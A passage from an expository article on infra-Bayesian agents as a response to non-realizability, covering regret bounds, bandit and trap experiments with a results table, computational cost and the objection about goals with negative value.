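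In Kosoy's practical example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips is stable, but residents choose between the beach and the cinema for unpredictable reasons, which may include the lights. The hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not how they divide between the two destinations. Kosoy acknowledges that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one, because it compares the agent with the best worst-case result rather than with the best fixed action in hindsight.

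In both papers, each round offers the same guaranteed reward as the one before, so no early mistake can permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. Neither paper proves guarantees like M's for a mixture of all describable credal sets.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working implementation. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two options in small problems. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure in four ordinary betting problems, and its behaviour exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

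In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses new probabilities for both arms each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always picks arm 1. But the Bayesian agents in the test were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2.

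They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. Taking only the closed box earns more on average if the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent did so. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent isn't told which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The experiment compares it with Bayesian agents that either maximize expected reward ("greedy") or use Thompson sampling.

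| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
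| 1% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disasters of a badly mistaken prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. The experiment also doesn't test non-realizability, because the Bayesian agents' priors included risky worlds but gave them too little weight. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then loses about 10 on average because of the trap, while choosing the better arm gains only 0.4. A greedy Bayesian that gave risky worlds more than about 4% probability would therefore avoid the better arm as well.

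### Does this solve non-realizability?

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with the weaker condition that the true law lies in one of the agent's credal sets. This condition can hold in an uncomputable world. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads has uncomputable digits but lies between 0.60 and 0.61. The set of all biases in that range has a very short description, and betting one unit on heads at even odds guarantees an average gain of at least 0.2 units per toss. The predictor that considered only biases of 1/3 and 2/3 for a fair coin would also benefit from a hypothesis that allowed every bias between them. Its best worst-case forecast would then be 1/2, which loses exactly one bit per toss.

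The condition can always be met trivially, because the set of all probability laws contains the true one. But no observations make that set more informative about the future. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses the related objection that modelling ignorance with sets can make learning from data impossible, and in response recommends sets that express near-ignorance instead of the set of all laws. The choice of sets is therefore a substantive assumption about the world, like the choice of M's hypothesis class.

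A program can also use only sets that have finite descriptions. There are only countably many of these, so they miss some regularities. Partial hypotheses let an agent act safely despite an uncomputable regularity, but not exploit it. In the earlier series of coins, for example, the biases are 2/3 or 1/3 depending on the digits of Ω. Someone who knew the digits could earn an average of 1/3 per toss by betting on the more likely side. The set "every bias is between 1/3 and 2/3" contains the true law, but its best guaranteed payoff is zero, so the agent doesn't bet. M does no better, since it in effect treats the coins as fair.

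For a predictor with unlimited computing power, the gain over M is therefore modest, because the rescaled version of M already learns computable patterns that cover only some of the bits. The gain could be much larger for a predictor that is smaller than its world. The 1,000-cell predictor in a million-cell automaton can't calculate a complete law, but it might well be able to use a set that describes a few easily computed regularities.

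Kosoy and Appel motivate their theory partly by remarking that the halting oracles needed to run universal induction are not among its hypotheses. M's class does contain laws as hard to compute as M, since M is itself a lower-semicomputable semimeasure, but the class is not closed under simple operations. If an algorithm can approximate a quantity from below, it can approximate the negative of that quantity only from above. So a machine that carries out Putnam's construction against M can produce a stream whose law is outside the class. A credal set that leaves the machine's output open does include that law.

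### Caution, cost and goals

Proponents say the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and has an ordinary prior over hypotheses. This is their reply to the objection that an agent that always assumed the worst could do nothing, since it could never rule out having a stroke in the next few seconds. If a hypothesis puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke and the evidence supports it, the agent will plan accordingly. Hypotheses under which disaster strikes whatever the agent does don't affect its choices, because they lower the value of every action equally.

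This reply is sound, but it makes the agent's caution depend on how its designer groups the possibilities. The agent with two arms would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 had paid more for a million rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. If the agent also considered the hypothesis "arm 1 pays at least 0.6 on average" and had low regret against both hypotheses, it would learn to exploit arm 1 whenever the added hypothesis was true. Learning is harder in the trap experiment because an agent that avoids the better arm gets no evidence that the arm is safe.

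Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not efficient and leave open whether an efficient one could achieve similar regret in problems where the agent moves between states. Aryal and colleagues reduce the work by storing only the corner points of each set, since an update never creates new ones. But even simple sets can have very many corners. For the first 600 bits of the half-lawful stream, the set has one corner for every possible sequence of the 300 odd-numbered bits, or about 10^90 corners. A practical algorithm would need to work from the set's short description instead.

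Another objection is that the theory can't express some goals. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) interviews Kosoy about an extension for agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Under this extension, an agent can only act as if no event had negative value. It could not, for instance, treat creating a suffering person as worse than creating nobody, which conflicts with most people's moral views. Critics argue that the restriction also follows from infra-Bayesianism in general, given some plausible extra assumptions. Kosoy agrees that this is the most serious objection to the extension, and that every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. The restriction doesn't affect the betting game or the regret bounds, because adding a constant to every payoff there makes them all positive without changing which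 action is best.
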